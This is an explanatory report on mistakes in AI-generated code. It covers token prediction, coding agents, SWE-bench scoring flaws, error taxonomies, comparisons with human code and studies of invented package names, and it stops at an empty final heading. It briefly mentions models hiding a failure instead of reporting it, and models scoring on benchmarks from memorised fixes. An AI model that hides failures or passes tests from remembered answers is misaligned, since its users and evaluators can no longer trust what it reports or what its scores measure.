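# Errors in AI-generated code that an experienced programmer would avoid, and what they mean for relying on models when work is not fully specified

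## How does a language model write code, and what does it have to go on?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. That text can be source code, the instructions a computer follows when it runs software. Programmers first used these models to complete single lines of code, and more recently to make whole changes to existing software. Models now write a large share of new code. Much of it works, but some contains mistakes that an experienced programmer would rarely make, such as calling a function that does not exist, breaking the project's conventions, or hiding a failure instead of reporting it. The causes of these mistakes, and the work people can safely give a model, depend on how the model produces code and what information it has while doing so.

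### A small request and the software around it

Staff at a company might use a web page to look through customers' orders. One of them types, "Add an export button to this page." They want a button that saves the orders as a file for a spreadsheet program, but they have left nearly all of that unsaid.

The page runs on perhaps a few hundred files of code. Programmers divide code into functions, named pieces that each do one job. A function named `load_orders` might take two dates and return the orders placed between them. Other code "calls" the function by writing its name and supplying the values it needs, its parameters. For common jobs, programmers usually download a package, a bundle of code that somebody else has published in a public registry, instead of writing their own functions. One such package might turn a table into a spreadsheet file. A piece of software's API (application programming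 interface) is the set of functions, parameters and rules through which other software uses it. Code that calls a function must use its exact name. If the package offers `write_sheet` and the new code calls `save_sheet`, the export fails, even though `save_sheet` is a sensible name.

The company keeps the project's code, documents and history in a repository, usually along with its tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks whether the result is correct. A test for the export button might create three orders, press the button and check that the file has three rows. To change the software, a person edits a copy and opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the changed lines (the patch). A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, reviews the proposal and either merges it into the main version or sends it back.

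### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a model processes a request, a small program splits the text into tokens. A token is a short string, often a word or part of one, sometimes a bracket or a run of spaces, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The text `load_orders(` might be split into the four tokens `load`, `_`, `orders` and `(`. The model takes the sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The surrounding software picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A forty-line function takes several hundred of these rounds.

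The probability of a whole sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first token of a short call, 0.95 to the second given the first, and 0.6 to the third given both, the three together have a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 0.51. The equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any way of producing text. Some critics still infer from it that long programs must contain an error.

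For the export button, the important part of the formula is the part to the right of the bar. The row begins with the request and every file the model has read so far, so each new token depends on them. If the row includes the file that defines `load_orders`, the correct name is by far the most probable continuation. Without that file, the probabilities depend on what programmers elsewhere tend to call such a function, and `get_orders` or `fetch_orders` may be more probable.

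### Training

A model's probabilities come from billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the developer sets in stages. In the longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text that includes public code. At each position, the developer's software computes a penalty, −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. Repeating this over trillions of tokens teaches the model the grammar of programming languages, the APIs of popular packages and how export functions are usually written. The model is not yet an assistant after pretraining, and may well continue "Add an export button to this page" with another feature request rather than the code for it.

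Developers therefore train the model further on sample requests with good answers, and then on comparisons, in which people or other models pick the better of two answers and the weights are adjusted to favour the preferred kind. For code, they also use reinforcement learning on tests. The model attempts a programming task many times, a computer runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to write out a solution or read the attempts. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the solutions there, and it is harder to apply where success is ill defined or slow to confirm. A test can count the rows in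 the exported file, but no test will check whether the accounts department can use the columns unless someone has thought to write one.

A model's weights normally don't change after training. Information the model takes in during a task is held in that task's sequence of tokens, and the next task starts without it unless a file or stored note carries it over.

### The loop in which an agent works

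On its own, a model only produces text. A coding agent is a model in a loop with tools, and the program that runs the loop is called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold lists the available commands at the start of the model's input. When the model writes one of these commands, the scaffold runs it and appends the output to the input, and the model continues from there.

The loop for the export button might go like this. The model writes a command to search the repository for the page's title, and the scaffold returns the names of two files. The model opens both, finds how the page draws its existing buttons, adds a new one, and writes a function that turns the orders into a file. It runs the tests, and one fails with a message that a date has the wrong format. Because the message is now part of the row, the model is likely to continue with a repair. It edits the line and runs the tests again.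 They pass, and it opens a pull request with a short description.

How well a model writes code depends partly on its tools. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, describe an early scaffold, SWE-Agent, with a viewer that displays 100 lines of a file at once, a search tool, and an editor that checks each change for obvious faults. They report that Claude 3.7, with the same weights, solved 62.3% of the tasks in a well-known benchmark with ordinary tools and 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Tools also determine which parts of a file the model has read. With SWE-Agent's viewer, a warning to programmers on line 140 has no influence on the code until the model opens the second screen.

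### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, was the standard measure of coding agents for about two years. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues introduced the original version in *SWE-bench* (2023), with 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python repositories. Each problem is based on an issue, which is a user's written report of a fault or request for a change, and the pull request that resolved it. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, the pull request had to be merged, link to a real issue and include changes to the tests, and those tests had to fail before the human patch and pass after it.

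The agent receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. When it finishes, the benchmark's software applies its patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and should now pass, which indicates that the fault is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and should still pass, which indicates that the patch broke nothing else they cover. A patch counts as a solution only if every test in both groups passes, and no one reads the code as part of the scoring.

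This works well when the issue contains everything the tests require. In one task from the mathematics package sympy, the issue gives a formula that makes a function crash, and the hidden test runs the function on the same formula and checks the result. In another task, from the package scikit-learn, the issue left out what the test required. A user reported that a setting had no effect and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's contributors had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives both examples. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 of the original problems, with three reviewing each, and dropped a problem if any of its reviewers found a serious defect. The reviewers flagged 38.3% for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for tests that might reject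 valid solutions. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the problems for these and other reasons, and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

The screening made the scores fairer, but it also removed the requests that leave something important unsaid. The remaining tasks are also narrow in other ways. Brand and Denain count 87% of them as bug fixes, and the reviewers estimated that about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer who knew the code less than an hour. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain observe that descriptions outside the benchmark can be vaguer, and that whoever asks for a change relies on the engineer's intuition and experience to fill in what is missing.

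Scores still rose quickly. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original set. GPT-4o reached 33.2% on the Verified set in August 2024, and by February 2026 the record stood at 80.9%. That month OpenAI stopped reporting the figure and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Those tasks, about 82 in all, make up a sixth of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. A model without prior knowledge of the answers could therefore hardly have scored much above the record. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests called for a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly require, and the model wrote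 in its reasoning that a later version of Django had this parameter. The fixes are public, and some of them were in models' training data.

SWE-bench Pro, a successor, did not stay useful for long either. Top scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The cause OpenAI named also matters outside benchmarks. People wrote these issues and pull requests for one another, often during long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description alone may not specify what the finished change had to do.

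### How capable coding agents are in late 2026

Coding agents can be capable even if the benchmarks that test them are flawed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that the agent should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account of METR's November update, which says that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its remaining gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Results are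 lower when the work must meet the standards of a working project. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote criteria for a patch they would merge, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, concludes that models follow careful specifications very well but struggle with unstated constraints. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used private company code so that models could not rely on remembered answers, and the leading agent resolved 38.8%, though on only ten tasks. Both tests came before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models at the end of the year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two on Epoch AI's own office tasks, which go beyond coding, and neither met the standard the institute sets for its employees.

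### What the model has to go on

For the export button, a model and a colleague of several years' standing can draw on the following.

| Source of information | A model in a coding agent | An experienced colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Public code and documentation | Very broad, up to the date at which the training data ends | Much narrower, from years of practice |
| The request | The words of the prompt | The words, and an idea of who is asking and why |
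| The project's files | Those it opens during the task, plus any public code it met in training | Those they open, and many they remember |
| Running the software | Test results, error messages and other tool output | The same, and a memory of how the software behaves in daily use |
| Past incidents | Whatever a file or the prompt records | First-hand memory |
| Conversations with other staff | Whatever someone has written down within the agent's reach | Meetings, chats and reviews in which they took part |
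| The people who use the page | Whatever the files or the prompt reveal | Acquaintance with them and their complaints |

A frontier model has read more public code than any programmer has, and a newly hired colleague would lack most of what the last three rows contain. A company can also give the agent access to some of that information by putting incident reports in the repository or letting the agent search its message archive.

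The files can supply some of what a request leaves out. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro noted that nearby code and the project's conventions can often resolve an ambiguity, and it treated a task as truly underspecified only when they cannot. Suppose that another page in the company's software already has an export button. An agent that opens the code for that page can see which file format to use, how to write dates and where to put the button. Now suppose that an earlier export sent customers' telephone numbers to an outside firm, and that the staff agreed over lunch to leave that column out from then on. A programmer who was at the lunch will omit it without being told. The files don't record that decision, so the agent would naturally read the request as asking for every column, and the resulting file would pass a test that counts the rows.

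## Which mistakes recur in model-written code?

Programmers explain each commit (a change saved to a repository) in a short message. In some of these messages they blame a model, as in "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" (GitHub's coding assistant). Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, collected several hundred such complaints from commits, chats and interviews, and sorted them into 87 types of issue. These complaints come from people at work, so they represent everyday programming better than a model's failures on exercises do.

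### Where the cases come from

The team searched a public archive of activity on GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, for commits from January 2022 to October 2025. Each commit message had to contain a word for repairing, a word for a fault, a phrase such as "caused by", and the name of one of 17 AI tools. The search returned 914 commits, and two people read each one because the wording can be ambiguous. For example, "Fix bugs by Cursor" may refer to bugs that the coding tool Cursor wrote or bugs that it found. If the readers couldn't tell from the repository which was meant, they excluded the commit. They also removed duplicates and commits that were no longer available, which left 230.

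People sometimes paste links to their ChatGPT conversations into code, issues and pull requests. The team gathered 6,491 such conversations and kept those that contained code, had 2 to 19 exchanges, and included an apology or concession from the model, such as "You're right!" That left 299 conversations with 1,863 exchanges in total, and the readers confirmed a coding mistake in 453 of those exchanges. Interviews with 20 users of AI coding tools (17 practitioners and three researchers) added 185 passages about specific problems.

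The readers built the list of types as they went. They described each problem as precisely as they could, then compared their labels and arranged them in a tree with eight main branches. New types had become rare by the end, falling from about one for every six commits in the first hundred commits to one for every 221 answers in the interviews. When both readers had labelled a commit, they at first chose the same main branch 65% of the time and exactly the same labels 40% of the time. Colleagues resolved the differences, but because of this disagreement the shares of the branches are approximate.

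These shares also cover only the mistakes that people noticed and admitted, so they don't give an error rate for model-written code. If a developer quietly repaired a line, the sample doesn't include that mistake. To see what the filters had missed, the team read 30 conversations without an apology, two of which contained relevant mistakes, and 30 over the length limit, which contained 128 such mistakes. All these mistakes fitted existing types, so the list looks fairly complete even if the proportions are not exact. The evidence is also somewhat old, because the archive stopped supplying the necessary details in November 2025. All the chats are with ChatGPT, because Claude and Gemini blocked the team's attempts to collect conversations.

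### Code that does the wrong thing

Functional correctness is the largest branch, with 38.8% of the cases. It covers code that doesn't do what the developer wanted, whether or not it runs.

In one commit, Copilot updated a script from version 3.5.1 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to version 3.5.2. The script contained a checksum, a 64-character string that is computed from the downloaded file and changes completely if the file changes at all. Copilot entered the right version number but replaced the old checksum with an invented one, so the script would have downloaded the correct file and then rejected it. Nobody can work out a checksum from the surrounding code, and a programmer would know to copy it from the OpenSSL website or compute it from the file. Tufano and colleagues advise developers to check every value of this kind, including access tokens and web addresses.

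Another developer, working on a polling service, wrote that a change by Copilot "was sorting poll options alphabetically for no reason". Alphabetical order is a sensible default for many lists, but poll authors usually choose the order of their options. Sorting would turn "never, sometimes, often" into "never, often, sometimes", which makes little sense.

The poll falls under algorithm design in the taxonomy, the category for code that takes an unsuitable approach from the start. This category has 71 cases. Of these, 54 come from conversations and only 7 from commits, probably because developers seldom commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. A study of repositories alone will therefore miss most of these failures. In one conversation, a developer wanted to restore the marks that show which syllable of a word to stress. The model's program treated each mark as punctuation and split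 the word in two. When the developer reported the results, the model adjusted the spacing, then the punctuation, then the word matching, but never changed the decision that had caused the problem.

Smaller slips are also common. In 44 cases the code did not handle an unusual input, such as an empty value. In 36 it called a real function that was wrong for the job, and in 32 it called the right function with the wrong parameters. One program checked for the Caps Lock key using key number 20, which was the letter T in the library it used. The team suspects that models mix up the conventions of similar libraries.

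A model can also drop existing features when it changes a program. A developer who was building a program in the language F# asked for a method named `Yield` that would fill in reasonable default values, and the model supplied it. When the developer then asked the model to extend the program to more types of data, the new version lacked the earlier methods, and the developer replied, "You left out all the Yield methods". Half of the interviewees had encountered incomplete features of some kind. In a chat, a model often rewrites the whole program for each request, and anything it fails to reproduce is lost. A coding agent edits files in place, which should protect the lines it doesn't touch.

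Agents still break working software. *TensorBench* (2026) tested agents on adding features to a numerical computing framework. The share of failed attempts that broke existing functionality ranged from 44.1% for Codex 5.3 to 65.4% for Gemini 3.1. In 19 of the failed attempts by Codex 5.5, a newer agent, every test the agent wrote for its own feature passed but an older test failed.

### Code that does not build, and code that is hard to maintain

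About a quarter of the cases are build and static errors, which stop a program before it does any work or can be found by a checking tool without running it. In 94 of them, the code referred to a name that the computer could not find, usually a function or attribute that does not exist. Another 87 had syntax errors or mixed up data types. In one commit, a developer fixed code for Nvidia's graphics chips in which the model had written `__global` instead of `__global__`. Models seem to make this kind of mistake most easily in specialised languages that resemble a more common one.

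Maintainability and readability problems account for 11.8% of the cases, and 19 of the 20 interviewees brought them up. Code with these problems may still work at first. In one conversation, the model wrote a component for displaying prompt descriptions, and the developer pointed out that the project already had one, `PromptDescriptorViewer`, and that "it should be reused instead". Someone who later fixes a fault in one component may not know about the other. An experienced colleague would probably remember the existing component. A model in a chat has only the files the developer has pasted in, and a coding agent finds the component only if it searches for the right thing before writing.

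The remaining branches are configuration (6.1%), performance (4.2%), testing (4.0%), documentation (3.6%) and user interfaces. Testing problems came up far more in conversations and interviews than in commits. Interviewees liked having a model write their tests, but several found the tests naive and said they missed important behaviour. In one conversation, the model based its tests for a function on guesses because, it wrote, it did not have the code, although it had written that function earlier in the same conversation.

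### Whose fault the mistakes are

Tufano and colleagues recorded the cause of a mistake when a conversation or an interview made it clear. They attributed 116 issues to the model, including 28 where it lost track of a long conversation, 27 where it invented part of an API, and 24 where it did not follow an instruction. They attributed another 70 to the prompt, of which 43 came from incomplete requirements, 24 from ambiguity and 3 from incorrect instructions. All 20 interviewees admitted that their own prompts had caused some of their problems.

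The conversations and interviews contain 638 confirmed exchanges and passages, so the reason for the error was clear in roughly three cases out of ten. Some reasons are also much easier to see than others. A call to an invented function produces an error message at once, whereas a missing requirement may go unnoticed until somebody uses the finished program. In addition, "Invented an API" names the mistake without explaining why the model made it. It therefore doesn't follow that models cause about 60% of the errors and people the rest.

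More seriously, the division depends on what one expects of a programmer. Suppose a developer asks for a new page and does not mention that the project already has a suitable viewer. One reader could call the request incomplete, and another could say that the model should have looked. An experienced colleague would look, so by that standard some of the 43 cases of incomplete requirements would count as model errors. Experiments that deliberately remove requirements can separate incomplete requests from model errors better than reading old conversations can.

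The figures show that neither the model nor the developer's requirements account for all the errors. In 24 cases the model ignored an instruction it had, so clearer requirements would not have helped. Knowing more about APIs would not have given the model a requirement that the developer never stated.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines complete records of 1,184 failed runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands. It classifies the decisive error in each run, the one that led to the eventual failure, as misused information, a missing ability or trouble with the environment. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each run and decided the final labels. Misused information was the main cause, which suggests that a fuller prompt would not have saved many of these runs. In half of the runs,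 the decisive error had occurred by the seventh step, but the typical run showed no visible sign of the failure until about the sixteenth.

### Errors that a compiler or a crash reveals

Earlier catalogues of model errors mostly came from short exercises. Tambon and colleagues examined 333 bugs in code from three early models and sorted them into ten patterns. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) lists misinterpreting the task and missing corner cases as the two most frequent of these. Developers replaced those models long ago, but both patterns are still common. Tufano and colleagues compared their taxonomy with five older ones and found that each covered 19% to 30% of it. Fifty of their types, including invented placeholder values, appear in none of the five.

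Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) also used exercises, but on a much larger scale. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, they had seven models attempt 1,651 programming-contest problems in C++, Java, C and Rust. A compiler must translate programs in these languages into a form the computer can run, and it rejects those that break the language's rules. The researchers analysed 86,726 faulty programs, of which 52,669 failed to compile and 34,057 failed with an error while running. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors, and its labels exactly matched those of human experts in 81% to 91% of a test sample, depending on the language and the kind of error.

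Most of the errors were elementary. Missing `#include` lines, which name the files that define the standard facilities a program uses, accounted for 56.6% of the C++ compilation errors. In Java and Rust, about 43% of the errors were type mismatches. The most common runtime error in C++, C and Java was reading or writing outside the bounds of a list. One Java program looked up the entry two places before the current one even at the start of the list, where no such entry exists.

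Rust's most common runtime failure was a different one, a number growing too large for the space reserved for it, which accounted for 44% of the total. Programs in the other three languages usually continue with a wrong number, so the same mistake produces a wrong answer instead of a crash. Nogueira and colleagues did not study wrong answers, because classifying them requires a judgement about what the program was supposed to do. Their figures therefore describe the mistakes that are easiest to detect.

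These basic errors also vary greatly between models. GPT-4.1-mini made the missing-line mistake 198 times in C++, while gpt-oss:120b, a larger and more recent open model, made it once. When the researchers asked models to reason step by step before answering, the mistake's share of C++ compilation errors fell from 56.6% to 40.7%. Sending the error message back to the model fixed the missing line in about 80% of cases, but only 12.4% of the programs then passed all their tests, because most also contained a harder error.

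An experienced programmer forgets such lines too, but the editor underlines the problem or the compiler rejects the program, and the programmer adds the line a few seconds later, before a colleague sees the code. The models in this experiment had to answer without a compiler, but a coding agent can use one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested models on an office-skills exam that required them to write code that produces documents. With the agent Codex, 98% to 99% of the programs ran successfully. Most of the marks the agent still lost came from code that attempted the right operation with a wrong parameter, style name or colour value, and a program with the wrong colour still runs without an error message.

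### Failures in whole projects

The same shift appears when agents build complete programs. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six coding agents written requirements for 20 projects from a platform that universities use to teach programming. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors. An automatic judge accepted 27.38% of the submissions. It rejected 41.86% for wrong answers and 13.91% for running too slowly, but only 4.52% because they did not compile. Agents could submit several times, so these are percentages of submissions, not projects.

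Some of the wrong answers came from missing parts. In a system for selling train tickets, all the agents built user accounts and train search but left out seat management. Other wrong answers came from errors in details. In a bookshop's catalogue, a search for the keyword "math" also returned books with the keyword "mathematics", because the code accepted partial matches instead of requiring the whole keyword to match. The slow programs often gave correct results but used an inefficient method. One task was to keep the ranking of a programming contest up to date, and the agents sorted all the teams again after every change, although each change moved only one team. With N teams and K changes, this takes time proportional to K × N log N, while a suitable data structure needs only K log N.

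A few failures had little to do with writing code. Agents left their own test programs in the files they submitted, and these clashed with the judge's. In several cases, an agent finished its work and saved it locally but never sent it to the shared repository, even though the instructions required it to do so and to check that the transfer had worked. Agents therefore sometimes missed requirements even when they were stated.

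The platform also has students' average scores on the same projects, which allows a rough comparison. The agents' scores in the table are out of 100 and are averages over five models in Anthropic's agent Claude Code.

| Project | Agents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter for the Python language | 9 | 46 |
| Contest ranking | 18 | 52 |
| Train tickets | 23 | 53 |
| Bookshop | 34 | 36 |
| Expandable list | 93 | 58 |
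| File storage with a tree index | 98 | 40 |

The scoring favours the agents because each received the mark for its best attempt, while the students' figures average all their submissions, including early drafts. One fifth of an agent's mark also came from a review of its code. Even so, the students did much better on three of these projects and much worse on two. The list and the tree index are textbook structures with many published versions. The ticket system and the contest ranking have many rules of their own that must work together, and a model cannot take those from a textbook. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the students' solutions to the file-storage project averaged more than 3,000 lines, compared with fewer than 500 for the contest ranking.

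More recent agents also fail mainly by getting wrong what the software is supposed to do. *BC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on code written in a specialised language for business-management software. Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 failed 176 of 505 attempts to fix bugs, and in 78 of those failures (44.3%) it changed the right part of the code in the wrong way. The researchers examined the 22 tasks behind these 78 failures and blamed misuse of the language or its APIs in only two tasks. More often, the patch left a case or a step unresolved, or applied the wrong business rule.

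### Do people make the same mistakes?

Eight of the 20 people Tufano and colleagues interviewed thought many faults in model-written code resemble human developers' mistakes. Almost all of them also knew of bugs they considered specific to AI. Nineteen said models produce code that looks valid but has subtle errors that are hard to spot by reading it. These are impressions, and people may remember strange mistakes better than ordinary ones.

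Measurements of finished code show smaller differences. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified model-written code by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They compared it with code of similar size from the same repositories, written before AI tools first appeared there. CodeQL, a program that scans for likely defects, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of model-written code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were nearly equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. The model-written code had relatively more warnings about error handling.

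The human code also had about twice the share of duplicated lines, 27.57% against 14.29% for the model code. Half of the interviewees nevertheless named duplicated code as a persistent problem with models. Both can be true, because a tool that detects copied text finds only passages that are the same or nearly so. It catches code that people copy and paste, but it can miss a second prompt viewer that a model writes from scratch, even if that viewer does everything the first one does.

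Over the following 30 and 90 days, people changed files with model-written code more often than other files, although a minority of cases accounted for much of the difference. This suggests that some problems are found only after the code has been in use for a while. Another possible explanation is that developers use models more for the parts of a project that are still changing.

Two studies found that merged pull requests from agents were not consistently worse than those from people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and counted how many were reverted (undone). The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's agent, Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ reliably from the rate for people. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same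 number from people, all in Python projects, by tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the faulty lines. The agents' pull requests introduced bugs less often, but the difference was negligible.

Human and model-written code can contain similar numbers of mistakes but different kinds. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares Python code by people and by several models, using the same automatic checker. Over 56% of the findings in the human code concerned interfaces, the places where parts of a program meet. In Qwen's code, the checker found 57,252 cases in which a function reused a name already defined elsewhere in the file, which was rare in the human code. Many such findings are matters of style and may never cause a failure.

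The repository comparisons all share two weaknesses. First, people selected, corrected and reviewed the model-written code before it became part of a project. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees had at some point abandoned a model's solution, and those solutions do not appear in any repository. Second, people choose which tasks to give an agent, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that these were mostly repetitive and well structured. The low rates therefore describe models supervised by people, on tasks that those people thought suitable.

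The studies also don't separate experienced programmers from beginners. They compare models with whoever contributed to the project, so a model could match the average contributor and still make mistakes that the project's best engineers would not. Three of the interviewees made this distinction, saying that the faults in AI-generated code may look like the work of junior developers but not of senior ones.

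## Why do models call functions and packages that do not exist?

Many of the complaints that Tufano and colleagues collected concern names that the computer could not find. A model may write an otherwise correct forty-line function whose first line loads a package that nobody has published. Names consist of tokens like any other text, so a model can generate a plausible name even if the real one was not in its training data.

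### How a model composes a name

For the export button, suppose the model has to call the spreadsheet package's `write_sheet` function without having opened the package's files. The package is obscure, so the training data contained that name only a few times. The data also contained thousands of other packages with functions for saving files, and those functions usually have names that join a verb and a noun with an underscore. After the package's name and a dot, the model might therefore give `save` a probability of 0.5, `write` 0.3 and `export` 0.1. If the software picks `save`, `_sheet` is very likely to follow, which produces `save_sheet`, a function that does not exist. This process does not include checking the name against a list of the package's functions. With a popular package, the same process usually gives the right name, because the training data repeated it often enough to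 outweigh the general pattern.

Invented packages arise in the same way. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* recounts how the security researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 coding questions to several models and found that one invented package, `huggingface-cli`, kept coming up. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and `huggingface-cli` is a command that people type to use its service. But to install the tool, they need `huggingface_hub[cli]`, where the brackets request an optional part of the package `huggingface_hub`. After a model has written `pip install huggingface` (`pip` is Python's installer), a hyphen is more likely to come next than an underscore, because web pages about the tool are full of the hyphenated command and many real packages have names ending in `-cli`.

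Some invented names follow a project's own naming scheme. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reproduces an answer in which Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, a package that nobody has published. The next line loaded `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`, which is real. Both names combine the word "exporter" with a kind of data and a destination or format.

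Experienced programmers who have forgotten the name of a function or package usually notice that they are unsure and look it up. A model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but the code doesn't show them, so `save_sheet` looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

### The first large measurement

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) measured how often models invent packages. The researchers gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that another model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in the answers, then asked each model which packages its code required and which ones the task called for. They checked all the names against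 lists of the packages in the public registries PyPI (Python) and npm (JavaScript).

The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of cases the package did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. GPT-4's rate was 22.2% in Lanyado's smaller test and 4.05% in this one.

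The researchers tested whether the invented names were accidents by rerunning 500 prompts that had produced one, ten times each. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. A name that returns in every run is probably the model's most likely continuation, so the random choice of tokens can't be the cause, though it probably is for a name that never returns.

Removing randomness from token selection reduces package hallucination only a little. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python for eight open models, and 19.3% when the software always chose the most probable token. Adding retrieved information to the prompt lowered the rate to 11.5%. DoLa, a token-selection method designed to make models' statements more factual, raised it to 32.3%.

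Few invented package names are misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues analysed were within two characters of a real package, and nearly half were at least six characters away. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages recommended for the wrong language. Only 0.17% were packages that had once existed and since been deleted, though the team had expected many. The rate of invented names was also about 10% higher for subjects that had become popular within the past year, which fits the idea that models make up names where they have little training data.

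Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, however. The researchers showed four models real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four recognised their own inventions with over 75% accuracy. Their weights therefore contained information that could have ruled out many of these names, but the models still generated them.

### Five models from 2026

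In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The figures below show invented packages as a percentage of all package mentions and come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 |
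| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 |

All five models answered each prompt once, without looking anything up or running the code. The rates therefore describe what models write from memory and may not hold for coding agents, which can do both.

Under these conditions the newer models did about as well as the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was no longer far behind the others. Small differences between the two studies mean little, because Churilov took package names from install commands and the lines that load packages, and did not ask the models follow-up questions. The test also did not show the models at their best, since GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning and the Claude models ran without extended thinking. All five now have stronger successors.

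The prompts about subjects that were new in 2023 still produced more invented names than the older ones, at 3.10% against 2.28% for the Stack Overflow questions. By 2026, the models' training data probably covered those subjects. This suggests that models can make mistakes when a fact is rare in their training data, even if it isn't missing.

All five models invented the same 104 names. Churilov suggests two reasons. First, tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and model developers all train on much the same tutorials. Second, models extend naming conventions too far. For example, code can load `@ember/service`, part of the JavaScript framework Ember, by that name, but it comes inside Ember's main package and can't be installed separately.

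Earlier versions of the paper reported 127 shared names. The figure fell mainly because those versions had counted some correct package names as invented. In Python, the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it. For example, a program loads the package PyYAML with `import yaml`. For the fourth version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries and removed 26 for this reason. Churilov also removed five names of packages that had existed all along and four names that were unclear or had been extracted wrongly. The stored data had actually contained 139 names, not 127, so the 35 removals left 104. The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

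### When an agent can check the name

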